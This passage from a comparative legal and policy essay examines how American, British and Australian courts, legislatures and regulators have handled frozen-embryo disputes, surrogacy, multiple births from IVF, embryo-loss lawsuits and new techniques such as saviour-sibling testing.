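Bennett Moses concludes that these cases cannot be reconciled. The court held the Litowitzes to their contract even though neither of them wanted the embryos destroyed. In Massachusetts, by contrast, the court declined to enforce a form that clearly favored the wife.

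Courts could take years to interpret even a signed agreement. Maureen and Steven Kass signed their forms in May 1993 and within weeks decided to divorce. The trial judge gave Maureen the embryos because he thought a woman controls an embryo in a dish just as she controls a pregnancy. On appeal, five judges rejected that argument but split three ways over what the forms meant. New York's highest court unanimously found the forms clear in *Kass v. Kass* (1998), when the embryos had been in storage for five years.

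Courts have taken three approaches to disputes over frozen embryos, which the Colorado Supreme Court describes in *In re Marriage of Rooks* (2018). Under the contract approach, judges enforce what the couple signed. Under the balancing approach, they compare what each person stands to gain or lose. Under the mutual consent approach, which Iowa adopted, nothing happens to the embryos until both people agree. Many courts look for a contract first and turn to balancing only if they don't find one.

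Contracts are predictable, but couples sign them when they are hoping for a baby, not planning a divorce. The Tennessee judges conceded that consent given at that stage is often not truly informed. Requiring mutual consent avoids holding people to old promises, but the Colorado Supreme Court pointed out that a couple who could agree would not be in court. This rule also gives a veto to whoever is content to leave the embryos frozen, and that person can demand something in return for agreeing, such as a larger share of the house.

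Balancing lets judges consider hardship, but it also lets their opinions about families influence the decision. Mandy and Drake Rooks had three children through IVF and six frozen embryos. Their forms left the decision about the embryos to the divorce court. The trial judge counted it against Mandy that she had no income and already had three children. The Colorado Supreme Court told judges not to ask whether a parent can afford another child, and not to rule against someone merely because of the number of children they have. It also barred them from asking whether the person could adopt instead, which the court in *Davis* had counted against Mary Sue. Three of the seven justices dissented.

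### The law through 2026

Schlesinger (2021), in *Disputes Over Frozen Embryos in Family Law Cases*, counted at least fifteen appeal court decisions nationwide and described the result as uncertainty. The contract approach has since persisted. Connecticut's highest court had already enforced an agreement to destroy embryos (Connecticut Public, *Connecticut Supreme Court Rules In Frozen Human Embryo Possession Case*, 2019). In June 2024 the Texas Supreme Court declined to hear a case that might have changed the legal status of embryos there, so a 2006 appeal ruling that written embryo agreements are valid still stands (Texas Tribune, *Texas Supreme Court rejects case that could have imperiled IVF access*, 2024).

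Other courts have been reluctant to decide these disputes. Michigan's highest court heard arguments in April 2025 about an embryo belonging to a divorced couple with four children, but then declined to review the case, leaving the former husband in control of the embryo, according to CBS News' *Michigan Supreme Court declines to intervene in frozen embryo dispute*. WDET's *Michigan Supreme Court rules in embryo custody case* (2025) reports that Justice Brian Zahra wrote separately to ask the legislature for standards, because he expected more conflicts as IVF becomes more common.

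Judges sometimes have to rely on old law to settle embryo disputes, as happened in Virginia. In 2023 a judge there decided that embryos could count as "goods or chattel" that a court can divide between former spouses. Fortune (2024) reported that his analysis rested partly on a nineteenth-century law about the treatment of slaves. Another judge took over the case and rejected his view in 2025.

A few state legislatures have passed very different laws on frozen embryos. Florida requires couples to make a written agreement in advance. Louisiana has forbidden the intentional destruction of IVF embryos since 1986 and requires courts to decide disputes in the embryo's best interest. Since 2018, Arizona has required judges to award embryos to whichever spouse intends to let them develop to birth, even if the couple had signed an agreement to do otherwise. The other spouse does not have to support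 the child. A couple in Arizona can therefore expect the opposite result from a couple in Massachusetts with the same dispute.

New disputes still arise. ABC News' *Couple who split after undergoing IVF go to court over 2nd embryo* (October 2026) covered Adam Rubin and Erin Millender, who were fighting over their frozen embryos during their divorce.

### Natallie Evans and the British rule

Under Britain's 1990 Act, a clinic may not store or use an embryo without written consent from both people whose egg and sperm made it. Either person can withdraw consent until the embryo is used in treatment or research. Clinics must follow these rules as a condition of their licenses, so one that ignored a withdrawal would risk its business.

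Natallie Evans was seeking fertility treatment with her partner, Howard Johnston, when doctors found tumors in both her ovaries and said they would have to remove the ovaries. By her account, she asked a nurse about freezing some of her eggs in case the relationship ended. The clinic did not offer egg freezing, and Johnston assured her that they would stay together and that he wanted children with her. In November 2001 doctors collected her eggs, made six embryos with his sperm and then removed her ovaries. The couple separated in May 2002, and Johnston withdrew his consent.

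Evans lost in the High Court in 2003 and in the Court of Appeal in 2004. The courts held that Johnston had agreed only to treatment together with Evans, which was no longer possible. The clinic's form had not offered him a way to agree to Evans being treated on her own. His promises did not bind him, because the Act does not let anyone give consent that they cannot take back.

Parliament let people withdraw consent because years can pass between freezing an embryo and using it. It wanted both people to agree to become parents at the time of treatment, and it gave men and women the same right to refuse. Parliament could have allowed exceptions, but a health department official testified in the case that the government had preferred a bright-line rule to one that depended on the facts.

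Evans then took Britain to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that European governments have violated human rights. In April 2007 its Grand Chamber ruled against her by 13 votes to 4. The majority noted that European countries had no common approach to the question, and it gave Britain wide discretion. It also valued having a clear rule, because this spared judges from weighing interests that cannot really be compared.

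Evans spent nearly five years in litigation even though a lawyer who read the Act in 2002 could have told her that she was likely to lose. A clear rule reduces the number of lawsuits, but it will not deter everyone who has a great deal to lose.

Many people thought the rule was harsh because Johnston could still have children with someone else, whereas the embryos were Evans's only chance of a genetic child. She had also relied on his word when she might have looked for another clinic. The four dissenting judges would have let the person who objects win in most cases, but with an exception for a woman who has no children, has no other way to have a genetic child and does not plan to use a surrogate. Their approach is close to the reasoning in *Davis*, but more precise.

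Parliament reconsidered the law in 2008 and kept the right to withdraw. It added a cooling-off period of up to twelve months, during which a clinic can keep the embryos after one person withdraws consent to storage. This gives couples time to talk, but it would not have helped Evans, because her embryos stayed frozen through five years of litigation and Johnston did not change his mind.

Bennett Moses predicted in 2005 that Evans would probably have won in the United States, though not in Iowa. Several later cases are a fair test of that prediction because they involved women who had faced cancer treatment. Courts in Pennsylvania in 2012 and Illinois in 2015 weighed the parties' interests and let the women use the embryos. In 2020 the Arizona Supreme Court ruled against Ruby Torres, who had frozen embryos before chemotherapy, because she had signed a contract under which the embryos would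 go to another couple. Her case had helped inspire a 2018 Arizona statute, but it came too late to help her. In the Virginia dispute, Honeyhline Heidemann also said the embryos were her last chance to conceive a biological child after cancer treatment, and she lost. Evans would have had a better chance in the United States than in Britain, but the outcome would have depended heavily on where she lived and which form she had signed.

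### Surrogacy in American courts

In the first famous surrogacy case, Mary Beth Whitehead agreed in 1985 to become pregnant with William Stern's sperm and give the baby to Stern and his wife, Elizabeth, for $10,000. Whitehead conceived without IVF, so she was also the genetic mother. In March 1986 she gave birth to a girl, whom the courts called Baby M, and then refused to give the baby up.

A New Jersey trial judge enforced the contract in 1987 and ended Whitehead's rights as a mother. In February 1988 the state's supreme court unanimously held that the contract was void, because New Jersey did not allow anyone to pay for an adoption or a mother to give binding consent to one before the birth. The court then treated the case as an ordinary custody dispute between two parents. It gave custody to Stern and restored Whitehead as the legal mother, with visitation rights.

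The judges said the legislature was free to change the law. New Jersey did so in 2018, thirty years later, after Governor Chris Christie had twice vetoed similar bills. The statute lets couples make enforceable agreements with a surrogate who is not the genetic mother, so it does not cover arrangements like Whitehead's.

*Johnson v. Calvert* raised a question that IVF had made possible: who is the legal mother when one woman gives birth to a child conceived from another woman's egg? Anna Johnson, a Black nurse and single mother, agreed to carry an embryo made from the egg and sperm of Crispina and Mark Calvert. Relations broke down during the pregnancy, and Johnson, who gave birth to a boy in 1990, sought parental rights. California's parentage statute let a woman prove that she was the mother by showing either that she had given birth or that she was genetically related to the child, so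 both Johnson and Crispina Calvert could offer proof.

In Johnson v. Calvert (1993), the California Supreme Court chose between the genetic mother and the surrogate by asking which woman had intended to bring about the child's birth and raise him as her own. One justice dissented and would have decided according to the child's best interests. A practical advantage of the intent test was that people could know before conception who the legal mother would be.

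The ruling also drew strong objections. The philosopher Anita Allen described the result as white people owning Black women's wombs, as Fox and Ziegler recount, although Crispina Calvert was Filipina. Other critics feared that wealthy couples would hire poorer women of color. The Calverts' lawyer answered that if men can sell sperm, women should be free to carry another couple's child. Fox and Ziegler note that the intent test also offered a route to legal parenthood for same-sex couples and others with no genetic tie to a child. The court was deciding a dispute between two women and could do little about the wider surrogacy market.

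In 1992, California's governor had vetoed a surrogacy bill as premature. The legislature passed a detailed statute in 2012, nineteen years after the ruling. It required the surrogate and the intended parents to have separate lawyers and to sign their agreement before any embryo transfer. By then California was a center for surrogacy, because people had been relying on the court's rule.

Some states acted much faster, usually with prohibitions. Michigan made paid surrogacy a crime in 1988, a few months after the Baby M ruling, and New York banned paid contracts in 1992. New York replaced its ban in 2020, and Michigan did so in 2024. Quick legislation served couples in Michigan no better than waiting served couples in New Jersey, who had little legal certainty during the decades they waited for a statute.

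### Surrogacy in Britain

In January 1985 a British woman, Kim Cotton, gave birth to a baby she had carried for an overseas couple through a commercial agency. The newspapers were outraged, and Parliament passed the Surrogacy Arrangements Act that July. The Act made it a crime to arrange surrogacy as a business. It did not punish surrogates or intended parents, who could still make private agreements. A later amendment confirmed that neither side can enforce such an agreement in court. The Act in some ways resembles the scare-driven laws that Warnock later warned against.

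Most of Britain's Warnock Committee wanted to outlaw surrogacy agencies, but two members, Wendy Greengross and David Davies, argued that the new licensing authority should be able to approve some of them. Parliament followed neither proposal exactly and let nonprofit agencies operate without a license. When surrogacy involves IVF, the clinic needs a license and must consider the welfare of any future child, but no regulator approves the arrangement itself.

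The woman who gives birth is the legal mother, even if the embryo came from two other people. To become the legal parents, the couple must ask a family court for a parental order after the birth. The 1990 Act set the conditions, and the orders became available in 1994. At least one applicant must be a genetic parent, the child must be living with them, and the surrogate must consent, which she can do only once the baby is at least six weeks old. The couple should apply within six months of the birth and should have paid no more than reasonable expenses, unless the court authorizes the payments.

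Judges have found these conditions hard to enforce. In 2008 the High Court heard the case of twins whom a Ukrainian surrogate had carried for a British couple. Ukrainian law treated the couple as the parents but British law did not, which left the babies stateless and without legal parents. Although the couple had paid the surrogate more than her expenses, Mr. Justice Hedley approved the payments. He observed that by the time such a case reaches court, refusing an order will almost always harm the child.

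In 2014 Sir James Munby, then the head of the family courts, granted a parental order on an application made about two years after the deadline. He did not believe Parliament had meant to deny a child legal parents because of a missed date. The next year he refused an order to a single father because the Act clearly required two applicants. Parliament opened parental orders to single people more than three years later.

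Comparing embryo research with surrogacy is useful because both operated under the same Parliament and courts. The HFEA can refuse permission before anyone creates an embryo, when refusal denies the applicant an opportunity but harms no child. A family judge decides after the birth, when the child is usually living with the applicants and depends on them. The statutory limit on payments to surrogates has therefore been much weaker in practice than the limits on embryo research. Part of the difference arises because couples can arrange surrogacy privately or abroad, where a British license would not apply.

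In March 2023 the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in England, Wales and Scotland, proposed something close to what Greengross and Davies had wanted. The HFEA would license nonprofit surrogacy organizations, which would arrange medical checks, counseling, independent legal advice and criminal record checks before conception. If the parties completed these steps, the intended parents would be the legal parents from birth, although the surrogate could withdraw her consent until six weeks after the birth. That November the government replied that it could not find parliamentary time for the reform, and the draft bill stalled.

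### Which method worked better?

Britain's statute was clearly more predictable for frozen embryos. An American couple needed to know which state's law applied, whether its courts would enforce their form, and perhaps how a judge would view their childhoods. For surrogacy, California was more predictable. After *Johnson v. Calvert*, a couple there could know before conception who the legal parents would be, while a couple in Britain had to wait for the birth, the surrogate's consent and a judge's decision. Predictability depended on whether either a court or a legislature had made a clear rule.

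American judges had more freedom than British judges to correct mistakes. In *Rooks*, the Colorado court could study a quarter century of decisions from other states and reject reasoning that had worked badly. The British court had to apply the consent rule to Evans, however strong her case was. But flexibility helps only if judges use it well, and the Virginia judge who relied on a law about slaves did not.

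Bennett Moses thinks the best result matters more than predictability in these disputes, partly because few couples have them. The dissenting judges in the Evans case offered a good compromise for frozen embryos. Most couples would still have had a clear answer, and a judge could have decided whether an exception applied by examining a short list of facts. Parliament could have adopted their rule in 2008, since a statute does not have to be as rigid as the one Britain wrote.

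Fox and Ziegler prefer public inquiries to courts when it comes to who is heard. They contrast the American ethics board's hearings of 1978 with the Davis case, where they say the court could consider only what the parties filed. That slightly overstates the problem. The American Fertility Society and 19 other national organizations joined the case as outside advisers. They persuaded the judges to rule on whether embryos are persons, even though Mary Sue had dropped the argument, and the court then borrowed much of its answer from the society's own ethics report. Organized doctors therefore had considerable influence, while future patients and people without lawyers had almost none.

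A public inquiry hears from more people than a court does, but in general terms. The Warnock Committee received hundreds of letters, yet nobody could tell it how the consent rule would affect Natallie Evans. Courts learned a great deal about Evans and Junior Davis, but only the American judges in Davis's case were free to let those details change the outcome.

Bennett Moses observes that taxpayers pay for a statute, while the people in a dispute pay for a ruling that later couples can use for free. She considers the extra burden slight because most of these couples are already divorcing, but the two best-known cases suggest otherwise. The Davises and the Kasses had each settled everything else and litigated only over the embryos. Mary Sue Davis lost, and the Tennessee Supreme Court ordered her to pay the costs of the appeal. British surrogacy has a different drawback, since every couple needs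 a court order to become legal parents, even when they have no dispute with the surrogate.

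## Which system made fertility treatment safer?

Multiple births are the best measure of safety, because Britain, the United States and Australia have all counted them for decades. They are also the biggest single health risk from IVF, according to a statement by the HFEA's chair, Julia Chain. Lost and switched embryos attract more lawsuits, but the three countries do not count them in the same way, so the evidence about them is much weaker.

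### Why doctors transferred several embryos

Twins and triplets tend to be born early and small. American babies from multiple pregnancies in the 1990s were seven times as likely as single babies to die in their first year, according to research that Bennett Moses cites, and the survivors had a higher risk of disability. Their mothers also face higher risks, including gestational diabetes and pre-eclampsia, a serious complication that involves high blood pressure.

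In IVF the risk depends mainly on how many embryos the doctor transfers. A comparison of forty countries in the late 1990s found a triplet rate of 1.1% where doctors transferred fewer than 2.5 embryos on average, and 5.0% where they transferred more than three. In the early years it made sense to transfer several, because most embryos failed to implant. Later studies found that for patients with good prospects, a third embryo raised the risk of triplets and brought no benefit. American doctors still transferred an average of 2.7 embryos to women under 35 in 2002.

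Many patients wanted multiple births. They usually paid for each attempt themselves, while insurance covered the pregnancy and birth, so having twins could seem cheaper than paying for treatment again to have a second child. In one survey of infertile women, a fifth said a multiple birth was the result they most wanted.

Clinics also had an incentive to transfer more embryos. Doing so could make up for a poor laboratory, and patients comparing clinics would notice only the higher success rate. The 1992 law on reporting success rates may have strengthened this incentive at first, because the federal government did not publish each clinic's rate of single births until 2003.

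Lawsuits did little to discourage doctors from transferring several embryos at once. Peter and Patricia Thompson, a British couple, signed a form agreeing to the transfer of two embryos. Their clinic transferred three, Patricia had triplets in 1997, and the couple won a claim for breach of contract. But few patients write a limit into their consent. A woman who agreed to six embryos and had triplets would have to sue for negligence, and the clinic could reply that three embryos might have produced the same result. Bennett Moses concludes that tort law might lead doctors to warn patients about the risk but was unlikely to change how many embryos they transferred. A regulator has the advantage that it can act on statistics without proving what caused one family's triplets.

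### Caps, guidelines and accreditation

Britain relied on fixed limits. In 1991 the HFEA barred doctors from transferring more than three embryos at a time, and a clinic that ignored the rule could lose its license. Bennett Moses found no reports of clinics defying it, yet the rate of multiple births among IVF patients did not fall, because laboratory methods were improving and each embryo was more likely to implant.

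The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists recommended a limit of two embryos per transfer in 2000, and the HFEA adopted it in August 2001. At first, doctors could transfer three in exceptional circumstances if they recorded the reasons. The HFEA later removed that discretion and allowed three only for women aged 40 or over using their own eggs.

The number of British babies born as triplets or more had risen fairly steadily since the 1980s, but it fell from 132.0 per 100,000 births in 2000 to 109.2 in 2001, 90.4 in 2002 and 63.9 in 2003. The HFEA probably deserves only part of the credit. Women who gave birth in 2001 were already pregnant when it announced the new limit, so something else must have caused the first drop, most likely the college's advice or doctors' own judgment.

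The limit was hard on some patients. Between 1996 and 2000 a woman known in court as Mrs. H went through eight IVF cycles, with three embryos transferred each time. Her doctor, Mohamed Taranissi, believed she had no real risk of a multiple pregnancy and needed more than three embryos to have a reasonable chance of a baby. The HFEA refused permission, and Mrs. H's side lost a judicial review in 2002. Taranissi pointed out that if her fallopian tubes had been open, he could have placed any number of her eggs and her partner's sperm directly in them. The HFEA could regulate that procedure only if it involved donated eggs or sperm.

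American doctors had only professional guidelines. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) declined to set any limit on embryos in 1994. It suggested three to five in 1998 and two to five in 1999, depending on the patient, and adopted firmer wording in 2004. The Society for Assisted Reproductive Technology (SART), to which most clinics belong, threatened to expel members that ignored the guidelines but had not expelled any when Bennett Moses wrote in 2005.

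Even weak guidelines may have helped. The average number of embryos that American doctors transferred fell fastest between 1998 and 1999, just after ASRM first suggested specific numbers. The share of American IVF babies born as triplets or more dropped from 13.5% in 1997 to a still-high 9.9% in 2000.

Most of Australia had no legal limit either, but the profession there enforced its own code. The Reproductive Technology Accreditation Committee, set up by the Fertility Society of Australia, told clinics to transfer more than two embryos only in exceptional circumstances, and warned them not to interpret the exception generously. It inspected clinics and asked for more information from any that reported too many multiple pregnancies. A clinic that lost accreditation also lost access to government drug subsidies and research grants.

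In 2002, triplets accounted for 0.6% of Australian deliveries after assisted reproduction. In the United States, triplets or more accounted for 3.8% of births from fresh IVF embryos made with the patient's own eggs. Bennett Moses cautions that the data are too limited for firm conclusions, but she judges the Australian approach best for reducing multiple births without lowering a patient's chance of having a child. In Australia, Mrs. H could have had her extra embryo if her doctor had documented the reason.

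Australia also allows a comparison between incentives and legal compulsion. Victoria legally required its clinics to be accredited, while New South Wales relied on the subsidies to encourage accreditation. In 2000, triplets or more made up 1.2% of births from fertility treatment in Victoria and 0.8% in New South Wales. Victoria's rate fell to 0.3% by 2002, but Bennett Moses had no later figure for New South Wales. On this evidence, the legal requirement added little, perhaps because few clinics could afford to give up the subsidies anyway.

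### One embryo at a time

Limiting transfers to two embryos prevents most triplets but not twins. The next stage of British policy began in 2005, when the regulator commissioned experts to report on the risks, according to HFEA's *Our campaign to reduce multiple births*. In 2009, after a public consultation, it set clinics a target for their multiple birth rate, which it lowered in stages to 10%. Clinics could best meet the target by choosing patients with good prospects and transferring one embryo at a time. Professional bodies helped write the policy and issued their own guidelines, according to a statement published by the Science Media Centre.

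In 2011 the HFEA made the target enforceable by making it a condition of clinics' licenses. Taranissi, who ran two London clinics, supported the goal of fewer multiple births but objected to using a license condition to reach it. The HFEA had to set aside one committee's decision on his objection and start again. The chair of a second committee stepped down over an appearance of bias, and a third committee took from December 2012 to March 2013 to finish the hearing.

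The HFEA then put the condition on his licenses before he could appeal. Mrs. Justice Patterson (2013), in *Assisted Reproduction and Gynaecology Centre v The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority*, held that the HFEA had no power to do so until the appeal was over, and that it had treated the clinics unfairly. She did not decide whether the condition itself was appropriate. A month later the HFEA gave up its dispute with this one license holder and removed the condition for every clinic in the country. The HFEA's *Removal of the licence condition relating to multiple births* (2013), a letter to clinics, explained that the dispute had already taken considerable money and staff time and would take much more to settle.

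The multiple birth rate, which had already dropped from 24% in 2009 to 16.9% in 2012, kept falling anyway. According to HFEA's *Multiple births in fertility treatment 2019*, it first fell below the 10% target in 2017 and reached 6% in 2019. HFEA's *Fertility treatment 2024* (2026) gives a preliminary rate of 3.2% for 2024, when doctors used a single embryo in 84% of transfers.

When the HFEA dropped the condition, it kept the target as guidance, still required every clinic to have a plan for reducing multiple births, and told inspectors to check the plans. But clinics evidently did not need the threat of losing a license over the target. The Progress Educational Trust reported that the HFEA's own compliance director, Nick Jones, credited the earlier decline to clinic staff who had reviewed and changed their practices.

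The United States has now reached about the same point without a legal limit. Twins made up 2.6% of American IVF births in 2024 and triplets 0.04%, according to ASRM's *For the First Time, More Than 100,000 Babies Born Through IVF* (2026). Doctors chose to transfer a single embryo in about 79% of transfer cycles.

The United States took longer than Britain to reduce multiple births from IVF. According to SART figures in The Washington Times (2018), twins and triplets made up 19.5% of American IVF babies in 2015 and 16% in 2016. Britain's rate was 16.9% in 2012 and 14.4% in 2014. The two countries may calculate the rate slightly differently, but the United States seems to have been about three years behind in the mid-2010s and then caught up.

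Better technique explains much of the improvement in both countries. Among British patients aged 35 to 37, births per embryo transferred rose from 6% in 1991 to 25% in 2019, according to HFEA's *IVF cycles surpass 1 million and UK fertility treatment is more successful than ever*. Patients lose less by transferring one embryo instead of two when that embryo has a good chance of leading to a birth, especially if the clinic can freeze the other for later. SART's *IVF Trends* also links the American move to single transfers with laboratories learning to grow embryos for longer before choosing one. But better technique does not reduce multiple births by itself. In the 1990s it made three-embryo transfers more dangerous, and the multiple birth rate fell only once doctors transferred fewer embryos.

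Sweden shows that a rule can speed up that change. Since 2002, its law has allowed clinics to transfer only one embryo at a time unless the risk of twins is very low. By 2004, almost 70% of Swedish transfers used a single embryo, many years before Britain or the United States reached that level.

Funding also matters, because patients with public funding or good insurance have less reason to transfer several embryos at once. One American survey found that doctors transferred fewer embryos in states where insurers had to cover IVF, though a later one suggested that this held only where the law did not restrict the number of cycles. In Britain, the HFEA found more multiple births in first cycles among privately funded patients aged 37 and under. But public funding cannot explain the most recent improvement, since the National Health Service paid for 35% of British IVF cycles in 2019 and only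 28% in 2024, while the multiple birth rate roughly halved.

Regulation therefore seems to have made IVF safer sooner. The United States caught up within a few years, but the delay meant many more premature babies there. Britain's success also depended a good deal on persuasion. The 1991 cap was legally binding but failed because it was set too high. The later target worked although no license condition enforced it.

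### Who publishes the American figures?

The latest American rates come from the clinics' own professional body. For decades patients could also consult data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal health agency that collects clinics' results under the 1992 law. Barbara Collura, who leads the patient group RESOLVE, told Connecticut Public (2025) that people could check clinics' claims on the CDC's website, and that the data had helped identify problems and improve the health of mothers and babies.

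Axios' *As Trump administration champions IVF, it cuts key CDC staff* (2025) reported that in April 2025 the Trump administration cut the six-person team that did this work. Clinics could still submit their results through a contractor that has collected and checked them for the CDC since 2004, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). The health department said that every position required by law would remain. The Hill reported that more than a dozen Democratic senators asked the administration to rehire the team.

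SART later released national results for 2024, but ASRM referred questions about the CDC's plans for the 2023 and 2024 data to the government. The immediate loss was therefore more of independent analysis than of data, which is still serious for a system that relies on patients to choose carefully. The federal check was never strict, either. A 2024 New Atlantis essay critical of the fertility industry noted that the CDC had proposed to stop requiring clinics to correct inaccurate data.

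Tennessee has since moved closer to the Australian model. Under a law that ASRM supported, the state's clinics must belong to SART to be certified. If SART expelled a clinic there, the clinic would no longer qualify for certification, as well as losing standing among colleagues.

### Lawsuits over lost embryos

Nobody knows how often American clinics lose or switch embryos because, as Fox and Ziegler note, no authority meaningfully polices such mistakes. A mistake usually becomes public only if the patient discovers it, sues and does not accept a confidential settlement. We therefore cannot say whether American clinics make more errors than British ones.

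The first American suit over the destruction of an embryo began before any IVF baby had been born. In 1973 a doctor in New York tried to fertilize Doris Del Zio's eggs. His department head, who had not approved the attempt, ended the experiment by taking the container out of its incubator. Del Zio sued, and in August 1978, a few weeks after Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born, a jury awarded her $50,000 for emotional distress. Del Zio's case was unusually strong because the department head had acted on purpose.

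Carelessness is harder to fit into tort law. Courts have traditionally limited claims for distress to people who were physically hurt or in danger, or who saw a close relative injured. A patient whose embryos thaw in a faulty freezer usually fits none of these categories. She has not lost a relative unless the embryos count as persons, and if they count as property, they have no market price. She may also have to prove that an embryo would have become a child, though most embryos do not.

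A Rhode Island judge found a way around part of this problem in *Frisina v. Women and Infants Hospital* (2002), a suit by couples whose frozen embryos had been lost or destroyed. The judge let the couples seek damages for their distress at losing irreplaceable property, but would not treat the embryos as injured relatives. For precedent, the judge relied on a case about a family whose basement an oil company had flooded with heating oil.

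Jonathan Will recounts in *Embryonic Children, Double Effects, and the Regulation of Reproductive Technologies* (2026) that thousands of embryos were lost in 2018 when storage tanks failed at clinics in California and Ohio. At least one Ohio couple argued that their embryos had been legal persons, but the case ended in a settlement with a nondisclosure agreement. In California, a federal jury in 2021 awarded about $15 million to five patients who had lost eggs or embryos. It assigned 90% of the fault to the company that made the tank and 10% to the clinic. The patients had a much stronger claim against a manufacturer for a defective product than they would have had against a clinic for carelessness alone.

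Patients have also sued CooperSurgical, which in December 2023 recalled a liquid for growing embryos because it lacked magnesium. They say their embryos stopped developing in it. Each of them will find it hard to prove that the liquid was the cause, because many embryos also stop developing in liquid that has no defect.

American patients can win large sums, but the result depends on who was at fault, how a judge classifies the embryo and whether the parties settle. Confidential settlements also keep other clinics from learning what went wrong.

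### The Alabama ruling

*LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* arose from the same gap in the law. In 2020 a hospital patient in Mobile, Alabama, wandered through an unsecured door into a fertility clinic's storage area and picked up some frozen embryos. The cold burned the patient's hand, and the patient dropped them, destroying five embryos from three couples.

The couples sued under Alabama's Wrongful Death of a Minor Act, which would let them seek punitive damages, money meant to punish the defendant. A trial judge dismissed these claims because he did not think an embryo outside the womb was a child. In February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court reversed the dismissal. It was the first time a state's highest court had treated such embryos as children.

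The majority noted that both sides accepted an unborn child as a human being from fertilization. They disagreed about whether the Act made an exception for embryos outside the womb. In 2018 Alabama voters had amended the state constitution to make protecting the rights of unborn children public policy, and the court held that judges must resolve any ambiguity in the Act in line with that policy. Justice Will Sellers disagreed. He thought the cases had little to do with when life begins and were an attempt to get punitive damages.

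After the ruling, a clinic could imagine a wrongful-death suit over freezing, thawing or transferring embryos, because each step destroys some of them. Several clinics stopped treatment within days and others stopped discarding unused embryos, although the ruling did not ban IVF or prohibit couples from discarding embryos. Will thinks the prospect of punitive damages may have been enough on its own to make them stop.

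Less than three weeks after the ruling, on March 6, the governor signed an emergency law. It gave anyone who provides or receives IVF services immunity from civil suits and criminal prosecution for the damage or death of an embryo. Patients could still sue the makers of equipment and supplies, but could recover only the price of the affected treatment cycle. Some clinics reopened, but the Mobile hospital where the accident happened announced it would stop offering IVF at the end of the year because of concerns about litigation.

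Alabama patients went from having perhaps the strongest claim in the country to almost none. The New Atlantis objected that parents now had no legal recourse if a careless clinic destroyed their embryos. The immunity law did not apply to suits already under way, so the three couples could have continued. All of them had dropped their cases by December 2024, and Will thinks the most likely reason is a confidential settlement. Opponents have challenged the law, arguing that it violates the rights of embryos.

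Louisiana handled the same worry better. The state has long given embryos some legal personality, and the Alabama ruling alarmed its clinics too. In August 2025 the legislature protected IVF providers from prosecution except for criminal negligence, but left the ordinary rules on medical negligence in place. Louisiana clinics can therefore treat patients without fear of a homicide charge and still have a legal reason to keep embryos secure.

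Alabama swung from one extreme to the other partly because it had no regulator to address clinic security. Neither the court nor the legislature required any clinic to improve it.

### What licensing caught and missed

Licensed British clinics have made serious mistakes. A clinic in Leeds fertilized a woman's eggs with another patient's sperm, and she gave birth to twins. The error, which came to light in 2002, was easy to see because the couple were white and the twins were of mixed race, but many other errors would not be. The High Court held in 2003 that the other patient was the twins' legal father, because the woman's husband had never consented to the use of anyone else's sperm. The twins stayed with the couple.

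The HFEA now requires clinics to double-check identity at each step where someone could mix up eggs, sperm or embryos. ASRM issued an opinion on this kind of checking in 2026, but American clinics are generally free to ignore such advice.

Paperwork failures were much more widespread. When an unmarried couple in Britain use donated sperm, the mother's partner becomes a legal parent only if both sign the right forms before treatment. After a 2013 court case revealed missing forms at one clinic, the HFEA told all clinics to check their records. Sir James Munby reported in a 2015 judgment that 51 clinics, or 46%, had found anomalies. Some parents learned years after a birth that they might not be their child's legal parent, and had to go to court to fix this.

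This reflects badly on the licensing system, since inspectors had visited these clinics for years without noticing the problem. But Britain knows the figure only because a regulator could order every clinic to check, which no American body could have done. Comparing only the known errors in each country is therefore unfair to Britain.

The suspension of the Homerton clinic's license in 2024 followed a similar pattern, but the HFEA also looks for earlier warning signs. According to the HFEA's *Minutes of Authority meeting* (2025), the chair of its Licence Committee told colleagues that rapid turnover among the people legally responsible for a clinic could be a sign of turbulence and broken rules. He added that some clinics were struggling to find qualified people for the role.

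Australia's accreditation system, which had reduced multiple births so successfully, had its own crisis in 2025. In April the company Monash IVF disclosed that a patient in Brisbane had given birth to another couple's child because staff had transferred the wrong embryo. In June it admitted another mistake, in Melbourne, where a woman who was meant to receive her partner's embryo had received her own. The company's chief executive resigned, and the country's health ministers ordered a three-month review that would consider moving accreditation to an independent body.

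The accreditation committee belonged to the same professional society as many of the people whose clinics it accredited. This tie was probably an advantage in persuading doctors to transfer fewer embryos, because they respected the advice and had helped to write it. It is harder to defend when a patient has carried a stranger's child and wants to know whether anyone properly inspected the laboratory.

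## Which system kept up with new techniques?

British law on assisted reproduction changes at three speeds. The HFEA can license a new technique on its own authority, as long as the 1990 Act allows it. Ministers can change some rules through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve but cannot amend. Anything else requires amending the Act, which Parliament has substantially revised only once, in 2008.

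American clinics mostly need no specialist permission, so a technique can reach patients as soon as a doctor is willing to offer it. But Congress has blocked at least one technique that Britain allows.

### A match for Zain Hashmi

Raj and Shahana Hashmi, a couple from Leeds, had a son, Zain, with beta thalassemia, a serious blood disorder. He needed regular transfusions and might die without a transplant from someone with the same tissue type. The Hashmis wanted another child by IVF. They hoped to choose an embryo free of the disease that matched Zain, and to treat him with blood from the baby's umbilical cord. The Act's drafters had not foreseen this kind of testing. The HFEA allowed it in 2002, according to BioNews' *Law lords back saviour siblings*, and said it would consider later requests case by case.

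That August it refused a similar request from another family, the Whitakers. Doctors could not test embryos for their son's illness, so the only reason to test was to find a match. The Whitakers went to a clinic in Chicago and had a matching baby in June 2003. In July 2004 the HFEA changed its mind after reviewing the evidence and finding no sign that removing cells from an embryo harmed the resulting baby, as BioNews' *HFEA allow PGD for HLA tissue typing* reported. The change took about two years and needed no legislation.

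The lawsuit over the Hashmis' treatment took longer. The HFEA could license tests of whether an embryo was "suitable" for transfer to a woman. Josephine Quintavalle, who led a group opposed to the testing, argued that "suitable" meant able to become a healthy child. A High Court judge ruled against the HFEA in December 2002. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in spring 2003, and the House of Lords sided with the HFEA in April 2005. According to BioNews' *What the House of Lords Hashmi ruling really means*, the judges thought Parliament had created a regulator to make informed and fairly quick judgments as technology developed.

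The BMJ's *Law lords give the go ahead for creation of "saviour siblings"* reported that the litigation had interrupted the Hashmis' treatment and that by 2005 they had been through six unsuccessful attempts at IVF. So even when a regulator decides quickly, its opponents can sue and leave patients waiting for the courts.

### Mitochondrial donation

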